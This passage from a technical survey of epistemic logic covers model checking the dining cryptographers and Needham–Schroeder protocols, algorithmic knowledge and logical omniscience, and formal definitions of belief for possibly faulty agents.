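Two diners can also break the anonymity by sharing what they have seen. Diners 1 and 3 together see all three coins and can work out that diner 2 paid. In epistemic logic, this is distributed knowledge. A group G has distributed knowledge of φ, written D_G φ, if φ is true at every point where all members of G have the same local states as now.

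Lomuscio and colleagues checked the protocol with three model checkers. Their formula requires that, if diner 1 did not pay and everyone has made an announcement, diner 1 knows either that none of the diners paid, or that one of the others did but not which one. For three diners it is

> AG((announced ∧ ¬paid_1) ⇒ (K_1 nobody ∨ (K_1(paid_2 ∨ paid_3) ∧ ¬K_1 paid_2 ∧ ¬K_1 paid_3)))

where "nobody" means that none of the three paid. One diner's knowledge is enough to check because the protocol treats all diners alike. The table shows the running times in seconds, with a time limit of 24 hours.

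| Diners | MCMAS | MCK | MCTK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 1.4 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 75 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 47,937 | 35 |
| 30 | 1.5 | over limit | 2.9 |
| 40 | 5.1 | over limit | 21 |
| 50 | 13.4 | over limit | 72 |
| 60 | 14.2 | over limit | over limit |

MCMAS took about 14 seconds for 60 diners, while MCK took more than 13 hours for 20. The knowledge operators seem to add little to the running time of MCMAS, since it took 13.0 seconds to check a formula without them for 50 diners. The MCK results are from 2015, and *Optimizing Epistemic Model Checking using Conditional Independence* (2016) describes an optimisation that can make MCK faster by several orders of magnitude.

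*Petri Net Based Symbolic Model Checking for Computation Tree Logic of Knowledge* (2020) adds the requirement that if the employer paid, this becomes common knowledge among the diners. The requirement holds because everyone hears the same announcements and can count them.

### Attackers who remember

Lomuscio and colleagues used observational semantics for all three tools in this comparison because none of the tools supported perfect recall with several agents. The anonymity they verified may therefore not hold against attackers who record everything they observe.

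In a single dinner, extra memory makes little difference, because a diner's local state can hold both coins and all the announcements. But suppose that all three diners announce "different" at the first dinner, then meet again and reuse the results of the coin tosses. This time the employer pays, so everyone tells the truth, and the announcements are "different", "same", "different". A waiter who hears only the second round learns that the employer paid for that dinner. A waiter who remembers both rounds also knows that diner 2 paid for the first dinner, because only diner 2's announcement has changed. A check of what observers know from the current announcements would miss this attack.

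Van der Meyden and Su (2004), in *Symbolic Model Checking the Knowledge of the Dining Cryptographers*, had already verified the protocol for an agent that notices every step and remembers all its observations. Their algorithm uses decision diagrams and handles only one such agent, which is all the anonymity formula needs. They argue that earlier methods for model checking security protocols could not verify this protocol, because its security depends on information that observers lack rather than on codes they cannot break. However, Steve Schneider and Abraham Sidiropoulos had verified anonymity for versions of it in 1996, using a model checker for CSP, a language that describes processes by the events they can perform.

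*Symbolic Model Checking of Probabilistic Knowledge* (Huang, Luo and van der Meyden) later extended the approach by adding probabilities with perfect recall to MCK, and tested them on the same protocol. *Abstraction for Epistemic Model Checking of Dining Cryptographers-based Protocols* (Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden, 2010) also extended it, by simplifying models of protocols that run many rounds while preserving what the agents know about each other's knowledge.

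### Authentication as nested knowledge

Authentication protocols let two parties confirm each other's identity, so here the aim is for them to gain knowledge. The Needham–Schroeder public-key protocol is a well-known example. Anyone can use Bob's public key to encrypt a message to him, but only his private key can decrypt it, and the same goes for Alice's keys. The protocol has three steps:

1. Alice sends Bob her name and a new random number, Na, encrypted with his public key.
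2. Bob sends back Na and his own random number, Nb, encrypted with her public key.
3. Alice returns Nb, encrypted with Bob's public key.

Boureanu, Cohen and Lomuscio (2009), in *Automatic Verification of Temporal-Epistemic Properties of Cryptographic Protocols*, check two requirements:

- When Bob has finished, he knows that Alice has Na.
- When Alice has finished, she knows that Bob knows that she has Na.

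Their program translates protocols from CAPSL, a standard description language, into ISPL for MCMAS. Each session a participant runs becomes an agent, whose local state consists of a step counter and the values it has received. The intruder becomes the environment. It intercepts every message, stores everything it can derive with the keys it has, and can send anything it can build from its stored data.

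In the tested scenarios, both requirements hold unless there is a corrupt insider, meaning that the intruder has the private key of someone the others trust. Such an intruder can, for example, run the whole protocol in that person's name, and Bob would finish without noticing that the person never took part.

The translation covered ten protocols. MCMAS found attacks on the basic goals of five of them, including Needham–Schroeder. It found attacks on the other five, all based on ISO standards, only when the intruder could learn secret keys. The searches took between 2 and 170 seconds per protocol and setting. According to Lomuscio and colleagues, the attacks on key-establishment protocols were already known.

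The nested requirement can fail even when the simpler one holds, as in an ISO protocol where the sender transmits a single message and gets no reply. The receiver can know who sent the message, but the sender cannot know that it arrived.

A person may also run several sessions at once, and each session is a separate agent in the model. Boureanu and colleagues therefore offer a second translation, in which Alice knows whatever her sessions know together, as distributed knowledge. Both translations cover only messages of limited length and a fixed number of sessions, with up to three agents per role in the tests. They would miss an attack that needs more sessions, although in practice most attacks need only a few.

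### Process equivalence and hyperproperties

Widely used security tools such as ProVerif and Tamarin can check privacy without a knowledge operator. The user describes two versions of a protocol, and the tool tries to prove that no attacker can tell them apart. To check that votes are private, for example, the user compares an election in which Alice votes yes and Bob votes no with one in which they swap votes.

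Halpern and O'Neill discuss an early definition of this kind by Schneider and Sidiropoulos. It counts a process as anonymous if replacing one person's action with another's always gives a sequence of events that the process can produce. In their example, either one person gives a charity 5 dollars or another gives 10. The process is not anonymous, because swapping the donors would have the first person give 10 dollars, which cannot happen. An observer who sees the amount knows who gave it.

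Equivalence checks and knowledge formulas are closely related, since an observer does not know a secret exactly when some other run looks the same and the secret is false there. An equivalence check for vote privacy requires one particular run to look the same, the one with the votes swapped. A knowledge formula is more flexible, because it can require that the observer be left with at least k suspects, or express what Alice knows about Bob's knowledge. However, the equivalence checkers ProVerif and Tamarin can prove results for an unlimited number of sessions, which the epistemic model checker MCMAS cannot do. Their search may never finish, and because they compare the two versions of a protocol step by step, they sometimes fail to prove privacy for protocols that are private.

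Hyperproperties are requirements on sets of runs. Logics for them can refer to several runs at once, as in "for every run in which the secret is true, there is another that looks the same and in which it is false". Bozzelli, Maubert and Pinchinat (2014), in *Unifying Hyper and Epistemic Temporal Logic*, compare one of them, HyperCTL\*, with KCTL\*, a branching-time logic of knowledge with perfect recall. They prove that each can express requirements that the other cannot:

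- KCTL\* cannot place a joint condition on how several runs continue, such as that two runs agree at every future step.
- HyperCTL\* cannot relate an unlimited number of runs at one moment. Knowledge often requires this. For example, an agent that sees only a clock knows p at noon if p is true at noon in every run.

HyperCTL\* with past operators can express everything that KCTL\* can, and translating a formula takes only linear time, so the choice between them is mostly a matter of convenience. As with KCTL\*, model checking the combined logic is decidable, but no fixed number of exponentials bounds its complexity.

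*A Logic of Secrecy on Simplicial Models* (2026) proposes treating secrecy as a basic notion rather than defining it through knowledge. In its models, each local state is a point in a geometric figure, and each global state joins the local states that occur together. In the server example, a line for s1 would join the program's "green" to the technician's "up", and a line for s3 would join "green" to "down". The logic defines secrecy directly on these points.

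### Codes that an observer cannot break

The clause for knowledge gives the wrong answer for most encrypted messages. Suppose Bob encrypts a random password with Alice's public key, and an eavesdropper's local state contains the encrypted message and the public key. Alice must be able to decrypt the message unambiguously, so only one password can produce it under that key, and the password is the same at every point where the eavesdropper has this local state. The eavesdropper therefore knows the password according to the clause, even if working it out would take longer than the age of the universe. A secrecy formula that uses K would fail for any protocol that sends secrets this way, however strong the encryption. The dining cryptographers protocol avoids this problem because even an observer with unlimited computing power cannot work out who paid from the announcements.

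If the modeller replaces every message that the eavesdropper can't decrypt with the same blank symbol, the eavesdropper in the model won't notice when someone sends the same encrypted message twice, though a real one would. For basic secrecy goals, Boureanu and colleagues check whether the secret is among the data that the intruder has derived, instead of using the knowledge operator K. Lomuscio, Raimondi and Wózna, in *Verification of the TESLA protocol in MCMAS-X*, use an extended version of MCMAS with separate operators for explicit and deductive knowledge.

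In *Challenges for decidable epistemic logics from security protocols*, Ramanujam and Suresh likewise note that encryption makes the meaning of knowledge subtle. They propose a simpler logic for which verification is decidable if the number of random values is limited. Halpern and O'Neill suggest replacing knowledge with algorithmic knowledge, so that a secret counts as safe if no observer with realistic computing power can work it out.

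## Logical omniscience and algorithmic knowledge

The clause for K_i implies that agents know every logical consequence of what they know, even consequences that nobody could work out in practice. Suppose an agent's local state contains the number 8051. The agent then knows that its number is 83 × 97, since this is true at every point where it has that local state. This holds even if the agent is a program that can only store and print the number.

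The proof uses the agent's cell, which is the set of points where the agent has the same local state as now. If agent i knows φ and knows that φ implies ψ, both are true throughout its cell, so ψ is also true throughout the cell and i knows ψ. A formula that is true at every point of the run space is true throughout every cell, so every agent always knows it. The monitoring program in the server example therefore knows that 8051 = 83 × 97, although its local state is only the colour of a light.

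Degrees of belief have the same problem. The probability that the agent's number is composite (not prime), given its local state, is 1.

Logical omniscience matters when an agent has to act on what it knows. For example, the formula AG(K_i p ⇒ say_i(p)) requires an agent to say p whenever it knows p. A program with a 600-digit number in its memory would violate this formula by not announcing the number's factors, because logical omniscience implies that it knows them.

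### Knowledge as the output of a procedure

Halpern, Moses and Vardi, in *Algorithmic Knowledge* (1994), give each agent a procedure for working out what it knows. The procedure takes a formula and the agent's local state, always finishes, and outputs "yes", "no" or "?". Algorithmic knowledge, written X_i φ, has its own clause:

> X_i φ is true at a point if and only if agent i's procedure outputs "yes" when given φ and i's local state at that point.

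"No" means that the agent does not know φ, not that φ is false. "?" means that the procedure could not determine whether the agent knows φ.

An agent's local state has to include the procedure it uses to answer questions. For any yes-or-no question, either the procedure that always outputs "yes" or the one that always outputs "no" is right, but an agent that can run both and has no way to choose between them doesn't have an answer. Halpern and colleagues therefore split the local state into a procedure and data. For example, two blackjack players may see the same cards, while only the expert has a good procedure for deciding whether to draw another. The modeller decides what belongs in each part, and can treat a decryption key as data or as part of the procedure.

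Nothing in the clause requires the answers to be right, so two further definitions are useful:

- A procedure is sound if K_i φ is true whenever it outputs "yes" and false whenever it outputs "no".
- A procedure is complete if it never outputs "?".

With a sound procedure, X_i φ implies K_i φ. If X_i φ is true at a point, the procedure outputs "yes" there, so by soundness i knows φ, and therefore φ is true.

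A modeller can check that the algorithm's "yes" answers are correct without using K_i. Because the agent's local state determines the output, AG(X_i φ ⇒ φ) is equivalent to AG(X_i φ ⇒ K_i φ), by the earlier argument about assertions.

A procedure that always outputs "?" is sound but useless. If a procedure is sound and complete for all formulas, X_i and K_i coincide and the agent is omniscient again. A program needs definite answers only for the formulas it tests, in the local states where it tests them. In the 2025 work on consensus protocols described earlier, MCK's synthesis produced such a procedure by replacing a test for common knowledge with a simple condition on the round number.

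Halpern and colleagues suggest that when designers talk about knowledge, they often mean algorithmic knowledge. A designer might say that agent A stops sending a message to agent B once A knows that B has it. In the program, A stops when B's acknowledgement arrives. A may have had enough information earlier, for example from a message that agent C could only have sent after B received A's, but A's program does not check for such evidence.

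### Trying divisors up to 50

Let n be the number in the agent's local state. To test whether n is composite, the agent's algorithm tries dividing n by each integer from 2 to 50 that is smaller than n. If one divides n evenly, the algorithm outputs "yes". If none does and n is below 51² = 2,601, it outputs "no", because every composite number has a divisor greater than 1 and no larger than its square root. Otherwise it outputs "?".

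| n | K_i(n is composite) | Output | X_i(n is composite) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91 | true | yes | true |
| 97 | false | no | false |
| 8051 | true | ? | false |
| 8053 | false | ? | false |

The procedure is sound, and it is complete for numbers up to 2,600. It gives the same output for 8051, which is composite, and 8053, which is prime. With a limit of 83, it would output "yes" for 8051. If the agent instead concluded that every number without a divisor up to 50 is prime, it would be wrong about 8051.

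If the procedure can also multiply, it outputs "yes" to "n is 83 × 97" but still outputs "?" to "n is composite", although the first statement implies the second. Algorithmic knowledge therefore depends on the wording of the question. To test whether an agent can find the factors, the modeller has to ask a question that doesn't contain them.

The definition also assumes that the procedure finishes within one time step of the model, so the modeller has to spread longer computations over several steps. An agent that tries one divisor per step, starting at 2 and with no upper limit, reaches 83 on its 82nd attempt. K_i(n is composite) is true throughout, but X_i(n is composite) becomes true only on that attempt.

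Step logics, which Jennifer Elgot-Drapkin and Donald Perlis developed to model agents with limited resources, work in a similar way. The local state contains the formulas the agent has deduced so far, and each step of reasoning adds to them. Moses suggested another definition in 1988, under which an agent knows whatever some algorithm in a given class, such as the polynomial-time algorithms, could compute. The modeller does not have to specify the algorithm.

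### An attacker that cannot break codes

As the previous section explained, the clause for K_i counts an eavesdropper as knowing a password that it has seen only in encrypted form. Most security analyses assume an attacker that Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao described in 1983. It can take messages apart and decrypt them with keys it holds, but it cannot break encryption. Halpern and Pucella (2012), in *Modeling Adversaries in a Logic for Security Protocol Analysis*, turn this attacker into a procedure. Let has(m) mean that m is part of some message the attacker has received, encrypted or not. The procedure answers the question has(m) as follows:

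1. Start with the keys the attacker held at the beginning. Add every key that it can read in the messages it has intercepted, and repeat until there are no new ones.
2. Take apart and decrypt each intercepted message as far as these keys allow.
3. Output "yes" if m appears, and "?" otherwise.

Suppose the attacker a intercepts m in a locked box, followed by the key to that box in a second locked box. K_a has(m) is true, because m is part of the first message at every point where the attacker has this local state, but X_a has(m) is false, because the attacker cannot yet open either box. If the attacker then intercepts the key to the second box, it can open both, and X_a has(m) becomes true. The secrecy requirement is therefore AG ¬X_a has(m).

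Both kinds of knowledge can appear in one formula. For example, K_Alice ¬X_a has(m) means that Alice knows the attacker cannot extract m. K describes what Alice can rule out, given the protocol, and X describes what the attacker can compute.

The modeller represents a different attacker by changing the procedure. Halpern and Pucella give the example of an agent that sends its secret key one bit at a time. The standard attacker never obtains this key, since it has no rule for putting bits together. Adding such a rule would make the attacker far too powerful, because it could build every possible key once it had seen a 0 and a 1. A better procedure checks whether the bits received so far make up the agent's key.

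Another of their attackers guesses passwords. In a simple login protocol, the server sends a random number and the user returns it encrypted with the password. An attacker who has seen both messages can test a guess by encrypting the number with it and comparing the result with the user's reply, without contacting the server.

If the attacker can also send messages, its procedure affects which runs are possible, because the attacker can send only what it can build from the parts it has extracted. A stronger procedure then gives the attacker more possible actions as well as more knowledge.

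### Procedures made of deduction rules

The attacker's procedure follows a few rules, such as "from an encrypted message and the key that opens it, derive the message". Pucella, in *Deductive Algorithmic Knowledge* (2006), studies agents whose procedures consist entirely of such rules. The agent starts from its observations and algorithmically knows whatever it can derive from them. Every rule then becomes an axiom about X_i. The one for decryption is

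> (X_a has(encrypted m) ∧ X_a has(key)) ⇒ X_a has(m)

Pucella proves that these axioms, together with the usual ones for K and a few that connect K, X and observations, yield every formula that is true in all models where the agents have at least these rules. But the axioms cannot in general prove that an agent lacks some knowledge, because an agent with further rules might have it. Proving secrecy requires showing that no derivation of the secret exists. For the attacker's rules, a program can check this in polynomial time for any given local state.

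An agent of this kind never loses algorithmic knowledge when it makes new observations. This suits an attacker that collects messages, but not an agent that draws tentative conclusions and later withdraws them. One agent's rules can also include a copy of another's reasoning, so that the first agent can work out what the second has derived from observations the first knows about.

### Procedures that use chance

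If a procedure makes random choices, it can give different outputs for the same local state, so X_i φ has no definite truth value. Halpern and Pucella (2005), in *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge*, solve this by treating the results of coin tosses as an additional input. A formula can then express the probability that the procedure outputs "yes".

They apply this to an attacker that also tries r random keys. Suppose the intercepted messages use k different keys out of N possible ones, where k is less than half of N. Unless the attacker is certain to extract m, its probability of doing so is below

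> 1 − e^(−2rk/N)

With 128-bit keys, 100 of them in use and a trillion guesses, this is less than 10^−24.

Guessing keys is sound, because the attacker can tell when a key has worked. Other randomised procedures can err. Michael Rabin's test for primes, for example, picks a random number smaller than n and uses it in a quick calculation. If n is composite, at least half of the possible picks show this, and the test never classifies a prime as composite. An agent holding 8051 would therefore probably find out within a few attempts that its number is composite, without finding either factor, 83 or 97.

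When a test does not show that n is composite, the procedure answers "yes" to "n is prime". It always answers "yes" when n is prime, but also does so in up to half of the tests when n is composite. Halpern and Pucella treat a "yes" as evidence that n is prime. They measure its weight by dividing the probability of a "yes" for a prime by the sum of the probabilities of a "yes" for a prime and for a composite number. The weight is therefore at least 1/(1 + 1/2) = 2/3.

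The probability that n is prime differs from this because it also depends on how common primes are among the candidates. If 1% of the candidates are prime and composite numbers pass half of the time, a number that passes one test has a 2% chance of being prime. If it passes 20 independent tests, the chance is over 99.9%.

Logical omniscience is a problem even here. If n is in the agent's local state, the agent considers only one value of n possible, and that value is either prime or not. The standard model then gives a weight of 1 or 0, which makes the test pointless. Halpern and Pucella therefore add mathematically impossible situations, such as one where 8051 is prime.

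### Awareness, lists and impossible worlds

Impossible worlds are one of three alternatives to algorithmic knowledge that Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* (2007), examine.

| Approach | The agent knows φ if |
|---|---|
| Algorithmic | its procedure outputs "yes" to φ |
| Syntactic | φ is on a list that the modeller has written for the current world |
| Awareness | φ is true in all worlds the agent considers possible, and the agent is aware of φ |
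| Impossible worlds | φ is true in all worlds the agent considers possible, some of which may violate logic or arithmetic |

The four approaches are equally expressive in the sense that, for any finite set of formulas, each has a model in which the agent knows exactly those formulas. For the awareness approach, the proof uses an agent that considers no world possible. Every formula is then trivially true in all the worlds the agent considers possible, so the agent knows exactly the formulas it is aware of.

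This trick does not work in an interpreted system, because an agent there always considers the actual point possible. Under the awareness and impossible-worlds approaches, whatever the agent knows must therefore be true, and Halpern and Pucella prove that for a single agent this is the only constraint on its knowledge. Lists of known formulas can still include falsehoods, and unsound procedures can still accept them. If the procedure is sound, algorithmic knowledge is a special case of awareness in which an agent counts as aware of φ whenever its procedure gives a definite answer.

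The awareness and impossible-worlds approaches differ more when probability is added. The awareness approach keeps the laws of probability, so logically equivalent statements always have the same probability. With impossible worlds, an agent can assign different probabilities to two equivalent statements because it hasn't noticed that they are equivalent. The probabilities of φ and "not φ" can also add up to more than 1. Impossible worlds are therefore better suited to modeling the uncertainty of someone who has not finished a calculation.

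The choice depends on why the agent is not omniscient. If the agent has never thought of some possibility, awareness is the natural choice, and economists mostly use versions of it. The modeller lists the basic facts that the agent has no concept of, and the agent is unaware of every formula that mentions one of them.

Algorithmic knowledge fits best when the agent lacks computing power and the modeller knows which algorithm it uses. If Alice wonders whether Eve has decrypted a message but has no idea how Eve would do it, Alice can instead use an awareness model with some worlds where Eve is aware of the content and others where she is not, and assign probabilities to these worlds.

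Halpern and Pucella prefer impossible worlds for modeling an agent who doesn't know whether 8051 is prime. An awareness model could have a single world, where the number is composite and the agent is unaware of this. That would describe the agent from outside, whereas the agent itself is considering two possibilities.

However, it is often unclear which impossible worlds to include. Halpern and Pucella suggest starting with every combination of answers to the questions of interest, then removing those that a simple test can rule out. The test might show that 3 is prime but be unable to determine whether a number with millions of digits is.

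### What the modeller has to supply

The definition of algorithmic knowledge implies very little by itself. A modeller can choose a procedure that outputs "yes" for any list of formulas, including false ones. Halpern and colleagues concede that without constraints on the procedures "there are no interesting properties of algorithmic knowledge in and of itself". The definition still guarantees that agents know, in the sense of K_i, whether they have algorithmic knowledge of a given formula, because the procedure's output depends only on the local state.

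Pucella makes the same criticism and responds by studying classes of procedures with more structure. His deduction rules show that this can work, since each rule gives an axiom, but the modeller still has to find the right rules.

The criticism is weak if an engineer built the agent, because its code supplies the procedure and a model checker can test whether it is sound. A decoder of a neural network's activations could also serve as a procedure, as a later section discusses. Halpern and Pucella warn that a "poor model will lead to poor results", so the modeller must make sure that the procedure uses only information the agent has. For example, a robot's procedure may use a sensor reading that depends on the distance to a wall, but not the distance itself.

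With attackers the problem is more serious, because nobody knows which procedure they will use. If AG ¬X_a has(m) is true, one particular procedure never finds m, but a better one might. In practice, some protocols that are secure against the Dolev–Yao attacker can be broken when the encryption has special mathematical properties, as exclusive-or schemes do.

Halpern and Pucella can include a family of attackers in one model by making the procedure part of the attacker's local state and adding the runs for each procedure. The family could even contain every polynomial-time algorithm. They expect that proofs about such a family may need cryptographers' methods, and that model checking is more promising for narrower families, such as the Dolev–Yao attacker with random guessing.

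### The cost of model checking

To check X_i φ, a model checker can run agent i's procedure once for each local state and mark the global states where the output is "yes". It doesn't need to compute where φ is true, because the procedure receives φ as text. Nesting X operators therefore adds no further levels of computation, unlike nesting K operators under perfect recall. To check X_T X_P down, for example, the checker only needs the output of the technician's procedure.

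Perfect recall can still make the problem undecidable, even with one agent. Suppose an agent observes the same signal at every step. Its procedure simulates a program for as many steps as there are signals in the agent's memory, and outputs "yes" if the program has halted. The procedure always finishes, but EF X_i φ is true exactly if the simulated program ever halts, and no algorithm can decide this for every program. This undecidability disappears if the procedure needs only a fixed amount of memory, because the modeller can include that memory in the model and treat X_i φ as a basic fact.

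The other approaches affect the cost in different ways:

- With the syntactic approach, the checker only looks up φ in a list.
- With awareness, the checker computes K_i φ as usual and then removes the states where the agent is unaware of φ. This is never cheaper than checking K_i φ and inherits all the difficulties of perfect recall.
- Impossible worlds enlarge the model. If an agent has not worked out which of 20 numbers are prime, there are 2^20 combinations, or about a million worlds, of which only one is possible.
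- Step-by-step reasoning also enlarges the model. The agent that tries one divisor per step needs a counter in its local state, and if it can have deduced any subset of m formulas, there are 2^m possible sets.

Some tools already take this approach. For example, Boureanu and colleagues checked basic secrecy goals by testing what was in effect the intruder's algorithmic knowledge.

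## Defining belief over local states

Under the clause for K_i, the monitoring program in the server example can lack knowledge but cannot be mistaken. In s3 the sensor is stuck, so the light is green although the server is down. An engineer might explain the missed alarm by saying that the program thought the server was up. K_i cannot express this because an agent can know only what is true, which makes "K_i φ and not φ" false at every point of every system.

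Describing mistaken agents therefore requires a notion of belief that allows beliefs to be false. Defining lying also requires such a notion, since a liar asserts something it believes to be false.

### What belief should satisfy

Logicians usually expect belief to follow the axioms of a logic called KD45, named after its four axioms:

- K: if an agent believes φ and believes that φ implies ψ, it believes ψ.
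- D: an agent never believes a contradiction.
- 4: if an agent believes φ, it believes that it believes φ.
- 5: if an agent does not believe φ, it believes that it does not believe φ.

Unlike knowledge in S5, beliefs only have to be consistent, not true. Agents are still logically omniscient, because they believe every consequence of their beliefs.

To define such a belief operator from local states, the modeller can mark at least one point as normal in each cell of points with the same local state. The agent believes φ if φ is true at all normal points of its current cell. Beliefs can be false because the actual point may not be normal. They are consistent because every cell has a normal point, and introspective because all points in a cell share the same normal points.

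The local state does not determine which points are normal. When the light is green, the program's cell contains s1 and s3. If only s1 is normal, the program believes that the server is up. If only s3 is normal, it believes that the server is down, and if both are, it believes only what it knows. The program and the run space are the same in all three cases, so the modeller has to add information about which points are normal or likely.

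The earlier argument about assertions applies to these beliefs too, since the local state determines them. If an agent's beliefs are never false, they are all knowledge.

An agent whose beliefs depend on normal points in this way also knows which of its beliefs are not knowledge. If the program believes that the server is up without knowing it, then by S5 it knows that it doesn't know, and so it believes that it doesn't know. If it also believed that it did know, its beliefs would contradict each other.

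People who are mistaken are usually not like this. Aucher (2014), in *Principles of Knowledge, Belief and Conditional Belief*, gives the example of a professor who is certain that a colleague's seminar is on Thursday when it is really on Tuesday. She takes herself to know the day, and it would be odd to credit her with knowing that she doesn't. Aucher reports a result by Wiebe van der Hoek about four principles that each look reasonable:

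- Agents know what they do not know.
- Beliefs are consistent.
- Agents believe whatever they know.
- Agents believe that they know whatever they believe.

Together these principles make belief and knowledge identical, and dropping any one of them avoids this. Aucher would drop the principle that agents know when they do not know something. It cannot be dropped in an interpreted system, because it follows from the clause for K_i.

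### Knowledge relative to an assumption

Moses and Shoham (1993), in *Belief as Defeasible Knowledge*, define belief as what an agent knows relative to an assumption α:

> B_i φ = K_i(α ⇒ φ)

Let α be "the sensor is working". When the light is green, s1 is the only point in the program's cell where α is true, and the server is up in s1. The program therefore believes that the server is up. This belief is true in s1 but false in s3. When the light is red, the program believes that the server is down.

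This definition needs nothing beyond the logic of knowledge, so belief is as well grounded as knowledge is. It runs into trouble when the agent knows that α is false. Suppose the program's local state also includes the result of a sensor self-test. In s3 the program then knows that the sensor is stuck. No point in its cell satisfies α, so K_P(α ⇒ φ) is true for every φ, and the program believes both that the server is up and that it is down. Moses and Shoham offer two variants that prevent this:

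| Definition of B_i φ | What the agent believes if it knows that α is false |
|---|---|
| K_i(α ⇒ φ) | everything |
| K_i(α ⇒ φ) ∧ (K_i ¬α ⇒ K_i φ) | only what it knows |
| K_i(α ⇒ φ) ∧ ¬K_i ¬α | nothing |

The variant in the middle row satisfies all of KD45, and with the self-test, it makes the program believe that the server is down when the state is s3. The basic definition does not satisfy axiom D. The variant in the last row violates axiom 5, because an agent that believes nothing does not believe that it lacks beliefs.

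The basic definition has proved useful for systems with byzantine agents, which may lie, break their protocol or have false memories. *Communication Modalities* (Kuznets, 2024) reports a proof that in a wide range of these systems, no agent can ever know that an event has taken place, because for every local state there is a point where all the events recorded in it are fake, as for a brain in a vat. By Moses's knowledge of preconditions principle, an agent that must act only after some event could then never act.

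The solution is to let α be "agent i is working correctly". A correct agent's beliefs are then always true, so it can safely act on them. A faulty agent may act on false beliefs, but nobody could count on it to follow the protocol anyway. Axiom D fails here too, since agents can sometimes find out that they are faulty, as *A Logic for Repair and State Recovery in Byzantine Fault-tolerant Multi-agent Systems* (2024) points out.

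Kuznets also uses belief to explain what agents can learn from unreliable messages. When agent j sends the message φ, the receiver learns only that, if j is correct, j believes φ. But if at most f agents are faulty and f + 1 agents send the same message, at least one of them is correct, so the message is true.

### Assuming that other components work

An agent can also rely on other parts of the system. In *Deontic Interpreted Systems*, Lomuscio and Sergot divide each agent's local states into allowed and disallowed ones, for example according to whether the agent has followed its protocol. They define what agent i knows on the assumption that agent j is working correctly as everything that is true at all points where i has its current local state and j is in an allowed state.

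If g_j labels the points where j is in an allowed state, the definition becomes K_i(g_j ⇒ φ). This has the same form as Moses and Shoham's definition, but the assumption comes from a component's specification. The operator satisfies axioms K, 4 and 5, but violates D if i knows that j is faulty.

In the server example, the modeller can treat the sensor as an agent and "stuck" as a disallowed state. If the sensor is assumed to be working correctly, the program can then conclude from a green light that the server is up, but this conclusion is false in s3.

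Lomuscio and Sergot apply their operator to the bit-transmission problem. Suppose a faulty receiver may acknowledge a bit that it never received. A sender that receives an acknowledgement then no longer knows that the receiver knows the bit. It does know this on the assumption that the receiver is working correctly, which excludes the points with false acknowledgements. If the designer adds a controller that blocks false acknowledgements, the sender only has to assume that the controller works. A receiver that sometimes fails to acknowledge a bit is less of a problem, since it never misleads the sender.

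### The most plausible points

A single assumption divides the points into two groups. Friedman and Halpern, in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part I*, compare them more finely, using a plausibility measure. It assigns a value to every set of points, and the only basic requirement is that a set is at least as plausible as each of its subsets. The values need not be numbers, and some may not be comparable with each other. The definition of belief is:

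> B_i φ is true if and only if agent i knows that φ is more plausible than ¬φ.

In a finite model where the agent's local state determines its plausibility measure, believing φ usually means that φ is true at the most plausible points of the agent's cell.

Suppose a point is more plausible the fewer faults it contains. Point s1 has no faults, s2 has one (the server has crashed), and s3 has two (the server has crashed and the sensor is stuck). When the light is green, s1 is the most plausible point, so the program believes that the server is up, which is false in s3. If a self-test shows that the sensor is stuck, only s3 remains possible, and the program believes that the server is down. The plausibility definition needs no special rule for this case, unlike the basic definition with an assumption.

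Three conditions are enough for KD45. The agent must not find plausible any point it can rule out, it must find something plausible, and the measure must ensure that an agent who believes φ and believes ψ also believes "φ and ψ". If α is true at exactly the most plausible points of a cell, Moses and Shoham's definition gives the same beliefs there.

The definition includes knowledge because an agent may be unsure what is plausible. In an example by Friedman and Halpern, Alice meets Bob on an island with two tribes, one that usually tells the truth and one that usually lies. She does not know which tribe he belongs to. What he tells her is plausible if he belongs to one tribe and implausible if he belongs to the other, so she does not believe it.

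The modeller has to choose the measure, and different choices can lead to different beliefs from the same evidence. Friedman and Halpern show this with a circuit of five gates that adds three bits. For the inputs 1, 0 and 1, the sum bit should be 0 and the carry bit 1, but an agent observes the reverse. This could happen if one particular gate is faulty, or if both gates in either of two other pairs are faulty.

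- If fewer faults are always more plausible, the agent believes that the single gate is faulty.
- If a set of faults is more plausible only than larger sets that contain it, none of the three explanations is more plausible than the others. The agent then believes only that one of them is correct.

Researchers on fault diagnosis have used both orderings. The choice also affects how beliefs change after further tests. If the agent ranks explanations by their number of faults, a new result that fits some of its current explanations eliminates the others. If the result fits none of them, the agent replaces them all with explanations that have more faults.

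In an infinite model there may be no most plausible points. Suppose an agent considers every whole number possible and finds any infinite set of numbers more plausible than any finite one. It then believes that the actual number is greater than 10, greater than 1,000, and so on without end, although no number satisfies all of these beliefs. This cannot happen in a model with finitely many states, such as those that MCMAS checks.

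### Probability above a threshold

Probability offers a more familiar way to compare points:

> B_i φ is true if and only if the probability of φ, given agent i's local state, is at least r.

The threshold r is a number above 1/2. The modeller has to supply both the threshold and the probabilities.

Suppose the server is up 90% of the time, and the sensor sticks on green in 2% of the cases in which the server is down. The light is then green with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.902, and so

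> P(up given green) = 0.9 / 0.902 ≈ 0.998

With a threshold of 0.99, the program believes at green that the server is up. In s3, which has a probability of 0.2%, this belief is false. With a threshold of 0.999, the program would have no belief about the server at green. Belief also depends on how often the server is up. If it were up only 10% of the time, the probability at green that it is up would be about 0.85 with the same sensor, which is too low for belief under either threshold.

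This definition limits how often an agent's beliefs are wrong, whereas definitions based on assumptions or plausibility orderings do not. With a threshold of 0.99, φ is false in at most 1% of the cases where the agent believes it, provided the model's probabilities are right.

*Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation* (Ying, Hillel and colleagues, 2025) uses a threshold in a model of how people describe others' beliefs. It counts an agent as knowing φ if the agent believes φ and φ is true. The program in s1 knows that the server is up by this definition, but not under the clause for K_i.

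Threshold belief satisfies axioms D, 4 and 5 but violates K. For example, suppose a lottery has 1,000 tickets, exactly one of which will win, and the threshold is 0.99. An agent believes of each ticket that it will lose, which has probability 0.999. It also believes that some ticket will win. These beliefs cannot all be true. The agent believes that the first ten tickets will all lose, which has probability 0.99, but not that the first eleven will.

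The same thing happens with servers. If five independent servers of the kind described each show a green light, the program believes of each one that it is up. But the probability that all five are up is only about 0.989, so the program does not believe that they all are.

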